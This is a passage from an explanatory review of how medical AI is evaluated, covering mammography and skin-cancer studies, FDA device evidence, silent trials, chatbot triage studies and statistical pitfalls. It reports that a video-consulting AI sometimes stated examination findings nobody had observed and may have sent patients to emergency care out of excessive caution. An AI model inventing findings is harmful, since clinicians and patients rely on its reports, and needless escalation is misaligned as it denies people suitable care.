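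The interval-cancer result is good news too, but some reports overstated it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that the AI-supported method reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The true effect could therefore be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI support would raise the rate by 20% or more, and they could rule that out, which is what "non-inferior" means in their paper. This result is valuable even if the rate did not fall, because the method removes nearly half of the radiologists' readings.

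The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by all the cancers found at screening or in the following interval, which gives 338 of 420 with AI support and 262 of 355 without. Two randomly assigned groups of almost equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI-supported group had 65 more. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or would never have caused harm. Screening is meant to find the first kind early, but finding the second kind also raises measured sensitivity and exposes women to treatment they do not need.

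Hernström and colleagues found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, with AI support and 45 without. After the trial's interim results, commentators quoted by medwireNews (2023) asked whether such extra cases reflected overdiagnosis. The full results are fairly reassuring, because about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous, and lowest-grade cases did not increase. Most of the other additional cancers were small invasive tumours. The next screening round should help answer the question, because if the AI found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up then.

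At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The trial never tested the software alone, so it cannot show whether the software makes fewer mistakes than a radiologist. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". A hospital that cited MASAI as grounds for removing the remaining radiologist would adopt a workflow that the trial did not test. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

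The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. The software has changed since then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, found that a newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The newer version is probably at least as good, but it would send a different set of mammograms to two readers. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They could check whether software updates change the results by continuing to count interval cancers.

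### Skin cancer in retrospective and prospective studies

Most research comparing AI with dermatologists has used stored photographs. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 studies, 94.3% of them retrospective, and combined the results of 19. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 prospective studies of melanoma.

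| | AI sensitivity | Human sensitivity | AI specificity | Human specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas, all clinicians | 87.0% | 79.8% | 77.1% | 73.6% |
| Salinas, expert dermatologists | 86.3% | 84.2% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| Laiouar-Pedari, dermatologists | 80.9% | 78.6% | 75.6% | 75.3% |

The AI's advantage is much smaller in the bottom row, which covers prospective studies, than in the top row, but much of that difference comes from comparing the AI with a different group of people. The top row includes general practitioners and other non-experts, while the bottom row has only dermatologists. Against expert dermatologists, the AI's lead in sensitivity was about two points in both reviews, though its lead in specificity shrank from 4 points to 0.3. Both the AI and the dermatologists caught a smaller share of cancers in the prospective studies, perhaps because the cases were harder.

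The prospective averages are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity ran from 64% to 95%, and results for individual systems ranged from 16% to 100%. Only three studies allowed a direct comparison of AI and dermatologists on the same patients. In all three, the AI had higher specificity but similar or lower sensitivity. In one, the AI caught 50.9% of melanomas and the dermatologists 61.8%, but the AI raised fewer false alarms. In another, the AI caught 81.6% and the dermatologists 84.2%, but specificity was 88.9% for the AI and 72.1% for the dermatologists. The dermatologists may have been more willing to order a biopsy when in doubt, so these results may reflect a difference in operating point as much as in skill.

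Researchers can still select patients in a prospective study. In nine of the 11 studies, they included only moles and other marks that already looked suspicious or belonged to certain types. This leaves out many of the harmless marks that people bring to a doctor, as well as any melanoma that nobody thought worth examining.

Only one of the studies measured dermatologists working with AI, which is how most clinics would use it. Their sensitivity was 91.9% with AI and 84.2% without it. The study included only 38 melanomas, so the improvement means they detected about three more.

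### AMIE in an urgent-care clinic

Google's AMIE had also outperformed primary care physicians in simulated consultations with actors. In those tests, the physicians had to communicate by text, which they rarely do at work. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025.

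One hundred adults with an urgent-care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their physician, who received a transcript and summary. Another physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output used each patient's records to determine the final diagnosis.

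No supervisor had to stop a chat. Among the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, ranking it in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. Other physicians, who did not know which answers came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own physicians, but rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

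This is encouraging for a first trial with real patients, and AMIE worked without medical records or a physical examination. But the study had no group of patients who saw a physician without using AMIE first, so it cannot show whether AMIE made care better or worse. It also does not compare AMIE with unaided physicians, because physicians had read AMIE's output before 44 of the 60 appointments for which they completed a survey. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

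That influence could also have affected the reference standard. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of a physician who may have seen AMIE's suggestions. AMIE was right somewhat more often in these cases, which could be because it influenced the final diagnoses or because the cases were simpler.

The safety result also has limits. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors also spoke to three patients to clarify or correct something, once to rule out a possible emergency. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The clinic had also already screened out people who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency and send the patient to hospital, which may be such a system's most important task. Brodeur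 and colleagues call the work a feasibility study and ask for larger comparative trials.

### What American regulators accept

A company can sell a diagnostic AI system in the United States without a trial like MASAI, and often without any prospective study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. About 97% had come through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not always require clinical testing.

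| Evidence in the public documents | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised study | 12 | 1.3% |
| Other prospective study | 41 | 4.5% |
| Retrospective study | 193 | 21.4% |
| Clinical study of unstated design | 259 | 28.7% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 24.1% |
| No information on whether there was one | 180 | 19.9% |

Some of the 259 studies of unstated design may have been prospective, so the true share could be higher than the 6% in the first two rows. Not every device needs a trial, since software that sharpens an image carries less risk than software that decides who sees a doctor. But a hospital cannot assume that an authorised device has been shown to work on live cases. The FDA has also been reducing its oversight of some digital products. In January 2026 it updated two guidance documents to let companies sell more of them without prior review, according to McDermott's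 *FDA loosens the reins*.

Two studies examined whether devices with less evidence were more likely to be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for company type and other differences, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it.

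Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, were less certain. They found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjusting for other features, they estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Recall rates also varied widely with the type of device, at 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone.

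Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy. A company may recall a device because it overheats, and a program that misses one cancer in three may stay on the market because nobody has counted the misses. The recall studies give some reason to prefer devices with clinical evidence, but the sepsis model gives a stronger one.

### Silent trials

A hospital can test an AI system on live cases before it affects anyone's care. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system processes each patient's data as it arrives, but the staff treating the patient do not see the output. Researchers later compare the system's predictions with what happened to the patients.

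In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that failed completely in one such test. They had built it at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. When they ran it silently on new patients between August and December 2020, the AUC was 0.50. The model predicted surgery for every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

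The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than the earlier patients and more often had the problem in the right kidney. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new files to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining the model on both sets of data, the researchers ran a second silent trial and got an AUC of 0.91. But specificity was still only 54%, so the model would have given false alarms for nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have thought the model was as good as it had been on the archive.

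Silent trials also suit systems that work on large numbers of routine images. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which software read chest X-rays in shadow mode. The hospital used the results to choose settings before radiologists saw any output.

A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the system, so it would not have revealed the problem with computer-aided mammography. It also does not remove verification bias. If the AI flags a tumour that no doctor suspects, the patient may never have the test that would show whether the AI was right. The researchers also need to decide in advance whether they would warn the patient's doctor in such a case.

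Researchers run silent trials in widely varying ways. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which found that researchers use inconsistent terms and have no formal guidance to follow. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write that guidance, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that hospitals should eventually have to run silent trials before adopting AI tools. A silent trial requires much less of a hospital than a randomised trial does. Kwong and colleagues needed five months of ordinary clinic visits to discover that their model could not read the hospital's new image files.

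## Tasks that benchmarks leave out

Most tests of medical AI begin with a written case, for which someone with medical training has usually already gathered and selected much of the relevant information. A patient might say, "I've been a bit off since the weekend." An exam question about the same patient might describe a 58-year-old smoker with three days of fever, a cough that brings up phlegm, and crackling sounds at the base of the right lung. To write that, a clinician had to ask about the fever, listen to the chest, and leave out unrelated complaints such as a bad knee.

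| Step | In a written case | With a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | The important symptoms are on the page | Somebody has to ask, and the patient may forget or misunderstand |
| Examining | The text gives the findings in medical terms | Somebody has to choose an examination, carry it out and interpret the result |
| Deciding what matters | The writer has removed most distractions | The bad knee may be irrelevant or an early sign of the disease |
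| Following up | The case ends with the answer | Test results arrive late, and the patient may get worse |
| Being understood | An examiner marks the answer | The patient has to understand the advice and act on it |

Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, interviewed Adam Rodman, one of the researchers who compared physicians with OpenAI's o1 model on 76 emergency patients in Boston. Using the hospital records available at each of three stages of care, the model diagnosed the patients at least as well as the physicians did. Nobody had edited these records for an exam, which answers one common objection to such tests. But hospital staff had seen each patient and recorded what seemed important. Rodman thinks language models are very good at combining information that a physician has gathered, but not at all good at examining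 a patient or noticing hesitation in a voice.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A written exam can be a fair sign of a young doctor's clinical ability, partly because those who take it have also spent years with patients. An AI system can pass the same exam without that experience, so its score is weaker evidence of clinical ability. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that exam-based benchmarks cannot measure clinical ability, and that much of the optimism about medical AI is based on these benchmarks.

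### Members of the public using chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten invented scenarios, such as a new mother who is always breathless and exhausted. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

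The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
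|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models they were using. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47% for the control group. All four groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, with no statistically significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group, and all four tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were.

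Some of the loss occurred because participants did not give the models the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In nine of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, since patients often don't know which ones matter.

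An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At most about half of the participants who had seen one then named one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were shorter, and 38.7% of the conditions on them were correct, so people were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

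The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed both replies. One suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, while the other advised seeking emergency care immediately.

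Even sound advice can be hard to follow. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on when to seek care, describes a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". The right next step is to ask about the symptoms, but the chatbot does this only at the end of a long reply containing relevant medical information. A doctor marking the reply might credit it for asking the question, even though a dizzy patient might never read that far.

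In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, compared with 35% for people using them, but this gap probably overstates what was lost in conversation. An answer counted as correct if any condition on it was relevant, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, which matters more to somebody who may need an ambulance. The models alone chose the right level in 56.3% of cases, about 13 points more often than the people using them. Even if every participant had described the scenario perfectly and followed the model's advice, they would have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten.

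#### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions from the MedQA benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Across models and scenarios, the exam scores had little relationship to how well users did.

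The researchers then replaced the participants with another language model, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the human results. They were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated the chatbots and had little idea which scenarios would confuse people.

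In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), the study's senior author, Adam Mahdi, blames a lack of construct validity and calls for tests with diverse, real users. The study comes much closer to the job than an exam does, because it includes giving a history and understanding the answer, which exams leave out. But participants read about symptoms that a doctor had already picked out and described in plain English. Real patients have to notice their own symptoms, often while frightened or in pain, but they can also answer follow-up questions that a written scenario does not cover. They might therefore do better or worse than the participants did.

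### Newer models

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better. Judging by AMIE's results with clinic patients, a system designed to ask questions can probably avoid some of these problems, although AMIE's suggestions went to a physician as well as to the patient.

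Recently published studies may cover older models. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) rated how well chatbots communicate, using conversations from Bean and colleagues' 2024 data. It used a scale that other researchers had designed for videos of doctors, and the two raters sometimes disagreed about how to apply it to a chatbot. When a model failed to reply, for example, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw hostility.

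Other researchers have tested newer systems, but without members of the public. heise's *ChatGPT Health* describes a test of OpenAI's health service that used 960 variations on 60 written cases and found weaknesses in medical emergencies. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that researchers tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 real cases. Marvin Kopka, who led the study, said that near-perfect exam results had not brought reliable medical advice for patients. These studies are useful for checking the advice, but they leave out the conversation with the user, where Bean and colleagues found most of the problems.

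A trial in China comes closer to a replication. Its registry entry, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes a plan to compare 6,360 adults using either a DeepSeek language model or a search engine on 48 short scenarios. Participants answered once before using the tool and again afterwards, which should show how the tool changed their answers. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry contains no results.

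One of the study's exclusion rules could favour the chatbot. It removes people in the chatbot group who finish in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finish in under three. Conversations may take longer than searches, but the rule could also remove more hasty users from the chatbot group. DeepSeek's models from early 2025 are also well behind those that people use now.

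### Consultations by video

In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) tested AI co-clinician, a Google system that consults with patients over live video. One component talks to the patient, while another follows the consultation and tells the first what to ask or examine next. Ten junior hospital doctors played patients in 20 scenarios and scored each consultation immediately afterwards. The researchers divided the 120 visits equally among primary care physicians, AI co-clinician, a simplified version of it, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. The comparison between AI co-clinician and physicians therefore rests on 30 visits each, and only three physicians took part.

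In the table below, a differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and red flags are signs of something dangerous. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis, general rating | 84.2% (76.7–91.7) | 73.3% (61.7–82.5) |
| Management plan, general rating | 90.0% (80.8–96.7) | 81.7% (71.7–90.0) |
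| Triage, case checklist | 91.7% | 91.7% (81.7–98.3) |
| Communication and counselling, case checklist | 91.7% (81.7–100) | 75.0% (61.7–86.7) |
| Treatment steps, case checklist | 88.3% (78.3–96.7) | 69.2% (54.2–81.7) |
| Red flags, case checklist | 86.7% (76.7–95.0) | 66.7% (51.7–80.0) |
| Physical examination, case checklist | 73.2% (64.3–81.5) | 51.5% (40.5–62.5) |

The percentages in the first two rows are converted from ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, so the 84% for physicians does not mean that they reached the right diagnosis 84% of the time. If 1 became 0% and 5 became 100%, which fits the reported numbers, the average ratings for differential diagnosis were about 4.4 for physicians and 3.9 for the AI.

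These two gaps are also uncertain. Physicians led by 11 points on diagnosis and 8 points on management, with margins of about 13 and 12 points either way if the two sets of visits are treated as independent. The true difference could be zero or more than 20 points. The evidence that physicians were better at physical examination is stronger, with a gap of 22 points and a margin of about 14. None of these margins accounts for the possibility that three other physicians might have performed differently.

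Shah and colleagues call the AI "statistically non-inferior" to physicians in communication and counselling, despite a 17-point gap. Unlike the MASAI researchers, they don't report deciding in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Failing to find a clear difference in 30 visits is not evidence that two groups are equally good.

#### Fluency without the examination

The AI did some things that a text chatbot cannot do. It watched a patient use an asthma inhaler and coached the patient to correct mistakes in technique. It also guided another patient through a shoulder test that suggested a torn or injured tendon.

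Its failures were also specific to the setting. It asked a patient to "follow my finger", though it has no finger, and did not properly ask a depressed patient about self-harm. Sometimes it reported examination findings that nobody had seen or heard, because they fitted the disease it suspected. A text-only test would rarely reveal this error, which Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion", because the text supplies the findings.

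General ratings missed some of these problems. The AI's rating for management plans was fairly close to the physicians', but it left out more of the treatment steps on the case checklists. Examiners developed general ratings for medical students, who often become less fluent when unsure. The researchers saw the same pattern in the physicians, but the AI remained articulate even when it omitted important questions. Fluency is therefore weaker evidence of competence in an AI system than in a person, and a rating scale can lose construct validity when researchers apply it to AI.

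The equal triage scores could also partly reflect excessive caution by the AI. In a case of unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, the AI tended to end the conversation early and insist on a trip to the emergency department. That was a safe choice, but a system that sent nearly everyone there would get such cases right too. The study could not fully test for excessive caution because it included no patients who had no underlying disease and whose symptoms would clear up on their own.

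#### Whether the patient or the model made the difference

In AMIE's earlier test with actors, the system put the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for physicians. Physicians did better than the system when the test moved to video. Part of the reason is probably that AI does better with text and people do better with patients, but too much else changed between the two tests to measure that effect.

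The video system used a different model, which had to answer quickly enough for a natural conversation. The researchers chose cases in which sights and sounds mattered, which favours anyone used to examining patients. Physicians could also speak instead of typing. A cleaner experiment would give the same cases to the same model and physicians, once by text and once by video, but Shah and colleagues did not include a text version.

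The results depended heavily on the choice of AI model. GPT-Realtime scored 17.8% on physical examination and 20.0% on red flags, which put it further behind AI co-clinician than AI co-clinician was behind the physicians. Because it could not take in continuous video, it had to request still images. A newer or better-designed system might close the gap with physicians on the same test.

The scoring may have favoured the physicians. The actors knew when they were talking to a physician, and both groups came from the same two medical centres, so some actors may have been scoring senior colleagues. The physicians also knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the actors' medical training made them unusually good at following instructions and describing symptoms, which probably helped the AI. The actors may also have rated the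 AI's manner generously. In the clinic trial of AMIE, real patients rated the chatbot's empathy considerably lower than actors had in earlier tests.

### Emergencies that change with time

Adding the missing steps back into a test does not always favour people. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a simulator that medical schools use for training. The model managed four virtual patients, one each with low blood sugar, pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure. It worked from screenshots, sounds and text, and had to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to start treatment.

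Unlike the patients in Microsoft's simulated cases, these patients could get worse while the AI was deciding, and medical tests took time. A benchmark that doesn't simulate the passage of time can't detect the mistake of waiting half an hour for a heart ultrasound, even an informative one, while a patient is bleeding inside the skull.

The researchers compared the AI with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and with one emergency physician. The AI matched or beat the students on completion rate, time and diagnostic accuracy. Most of its actions closely resembled the physician's, and it tended to order the most informative tests first. Its stated confidence predicted fairly well whether it was right, which would help a hospital decide when a person should take over.

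This is good evidence that a language model can manage a sequence of decisions, not just answer a question, but weaker evidence that it can replace an emergency doctor. Students are still learning, and some may have used the simulator to experiment. One physician and four cases are too few to represent the range of expert performance or the work of an emergency department. The simulator also limits what can go wrong, because its patients respond in programmed ways to a fixed set of actions.

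The AI talked to its patients less than the students or the physician did. The researchers tracked communication as a separate measure of quality, but a user could complete a case without communicating much. The completion rate is therefore a reasonably valid measure of stabilising a simulated patient, but a much less valid measure of emergency care, where a patient may refuse a treatment that nobody has explained.

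### Testing for medical superintelligence

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, considers how to recognise AI that is far better at medicine than any doctor. Its supplementary tables list eight comparisons of AI systems with physicians, and the AI scored higher in all eight. The comment warns that such results do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care, because most of the studies used simulated cases or tidy written summaries.

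It lists several limitations. Three of the studies had physicians consult with actors by text chat. In the emergency department comparison by Ferber and colleagues, the patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know much more about what was wrong. A simulated patient built from such a summary may give clearer answers than someone who has just arrived.

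Doctors in one of these studies, like the public in the study by Bean and colleagues, got little of the benefit that the AI's high score on its own would suggest. On six written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and physicians with access to it scored 76%.

The comment's supplement also describes nine benchmarks, some of which include parts of the job that other benchmarks leave out. In PhysicianBench, an AI agent has to find information and carry out tasks in a simulated record system, with an average of 27 actions per task. SCT-Bench tests whether a model revises its judgments appropriately when given new information, and models that do very well on multiple-choice exams may still do poorly on it. NOHARM uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. Across 31 models, the recommendations had the potential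 for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and scores on older benchmarks only moderately predicted a model's safety.

A test that met all these objections would begin with patients whom no doctor had yet assessed and include complaints that turn out to be harmless. Physicians would work with their usual tools and colleagues, and researchers would follow the patients long enough to learn whether they recovered. This would cost far more than a set of exam questions, and an early version would need doctors ready to step in. But it would support a claim about medical care that a written test alone cannot.

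Following patients matters because improving clinicians' recorded decisions does not always improve patients' health. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial of an AI assistant in Kenyan primary care clinics. The assistant improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded but did not affect the trial's main clinical outcome, the rate of treatment failure.

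## Which results get reported and repeated

A study can use realistic cases, suitable doctors and a sound reference standard, and still mislead people because of the results someone picks out afterwards. Researchers usually have many results to choose from. With three measures of accuracy, four thresholds, five patient groups and three points in each patient's care, for example, they can compare the AI with the doctors in 180 ways. Journalists and vendors then choose again among the published studies.

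The choice of measure can change a result. Software may give the breast with the tumour a high score because of a harmless spot, while overlooking the tumour itself. This counts as a detection when results are scored by breast, but as a miss when they are scored by lesion. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, used both methods to compare a commercial AI system with 1,258 trained human readers, which is a good way to test whether the choice matters.

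### How chance produces false wins

Suppose an AI system and a group of doctors are equally good. A researcher makes ten independent comparisons between them, each with a 5% chance of showing a false win for the AI. The chance that all ten avoid this is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so:

*chance of at least one false win = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%*

With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 64%. Comparisons that use the same patients are not independent, so trying ten thresholds on one set of scans carries a smaller risk than ten independent comparisons would, but usually still more than the 5% risk of a single comparison.

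Picking the best result also exaggerates the AI's advantage. Suppose ten hospitals each test the AI on 200 cases and their doctors on another 200, and both have a true accuracy of 80%. In the hospital where the AI does best relative to the doctors, it will still lead by about 6 percentage points on average.

### An AI's curve against a doctor's single point

An AI system has one sensitivity and one specificity at each decision threshold. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUC is the area under it. A radiologist who only decides whether to recall each patient has only one pair, which is a single point on the same chart.

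Comparing the AI's AUC with that point is unfair to the radiologist. An analyst can turn the point into an area by joining it to two corners of the chart with straight lines, which gives the average of sensitivity and specificity. For a radiologist with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, this is 0.85. An AI whose curve runs through the same point would have an AUC of about 0.93 if its scores for healthy and diseased cases follow bell curves of equal width. The AI looks much better, even though it catches the same number of cancers as the radiologist when both raise the same number of false alarms. The extra area comes from thresholds at which nobody tested the radiologist.

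Anyone with the whole curve can also choose the threshold after seeing the results, picking the one at which the AI beats the doctors by the widest margin. A fairer test fixes the threshold beforehand, using separate data.

Averaging the doctors' results can also bias the comparison. The three radiologists below are equally good at telling diseased scans from healthy ones, but differ in how readily they call a patient back.

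| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about recalling | 64% | 95% |
| In between | 84% | 84% |
| Quick to recall | 95% | 64% |
| Average of the three | 81% | 81% |

All three radiologists lie on the same ROC curve. Because the curve bulges upwards, the average of several points on it falls below it, and here the average has lower sensitivity and specificity than the middle radiologist. An AI of the same ability, set to 84% on both measures, would beat the "average radiologist" by three points on each without being better than any of the three. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the AI with each radiologist at that radiologist's own specificity, then averaging the differences.

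### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models

The Boston study of 76 emergency patients shows why it matters which results people repeat. It was one of six experiments reported in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The other five used written cases and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 model.

The first used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and included it somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting very close or potentially helpful suggestions raises the figure to 97.9%. On the 101 puzzles for which an earlier study had physicians' answers, the model did better than the physicians.

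Three more experiments gave the scores below. Attending physicians have finished their training, while residents are still in it.

| Task | o1-preview | Physicians | Statistically clear lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining their reasoning on 20 teaching cases, share of perfect scores | 98% | Attending physicians 35%, residents 22% | Yes |
| Managing five cases, median score | 89% | 34% | Yes |
| Diagnosing six cases, median score | 97% | 74% | No |

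In the last row, the AI's estimated lead was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The AI may well have been better, but six cases were too few to establish that. The teaching cases also listed dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and the model's advantage over physicians on these was not statistically clear. In the fifth experiment, 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. The model's estimates were about as good as those of GPT-4, an older model. On a heart case, its estimates after the test result were much better than the practitioners'.

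Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), claimed superhuman performance in every experiment, although the six diagnostic cases had given the same inconclusive result. The researchers dropped the word "superhuman" before *Science* published the study.

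#### The 89% and the 34%

The largest gap came from the management cases, and critics had good reason to question it. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the scoring mostly gave points for each correct item and took none away for unnecessary tests. One question about unexplained weight loss had 22 items that could earn points, and an abdominal scan earned as much as asking whether the patient could afford food. This scoring favours long answers. Peter Brodeur himself told Fortune that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*).

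However, long answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also write long lists and it scored only 42% on the same cases.

The physicians' scores in five of the six experiments came from earlier studies. Brodeur and colleagues reused the cases from those studies, so allenlimd is wrong to say the physicians had different cases. But different people graded the AI's answers, and they may have been more or less generous than the original graders.

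#### The 76 emergency patients

The emergency experiment was better designed. GPT-4o, the full o1 model and two physicians all received the same records from three stages of care. Each could list up to five diagnoses, so a long list brought no advantage. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted to the hospital. Two other physicians, both co-authors of the paper, had studied each patient's full record to settle the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

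The table shows how many lists contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. The patient counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After an emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

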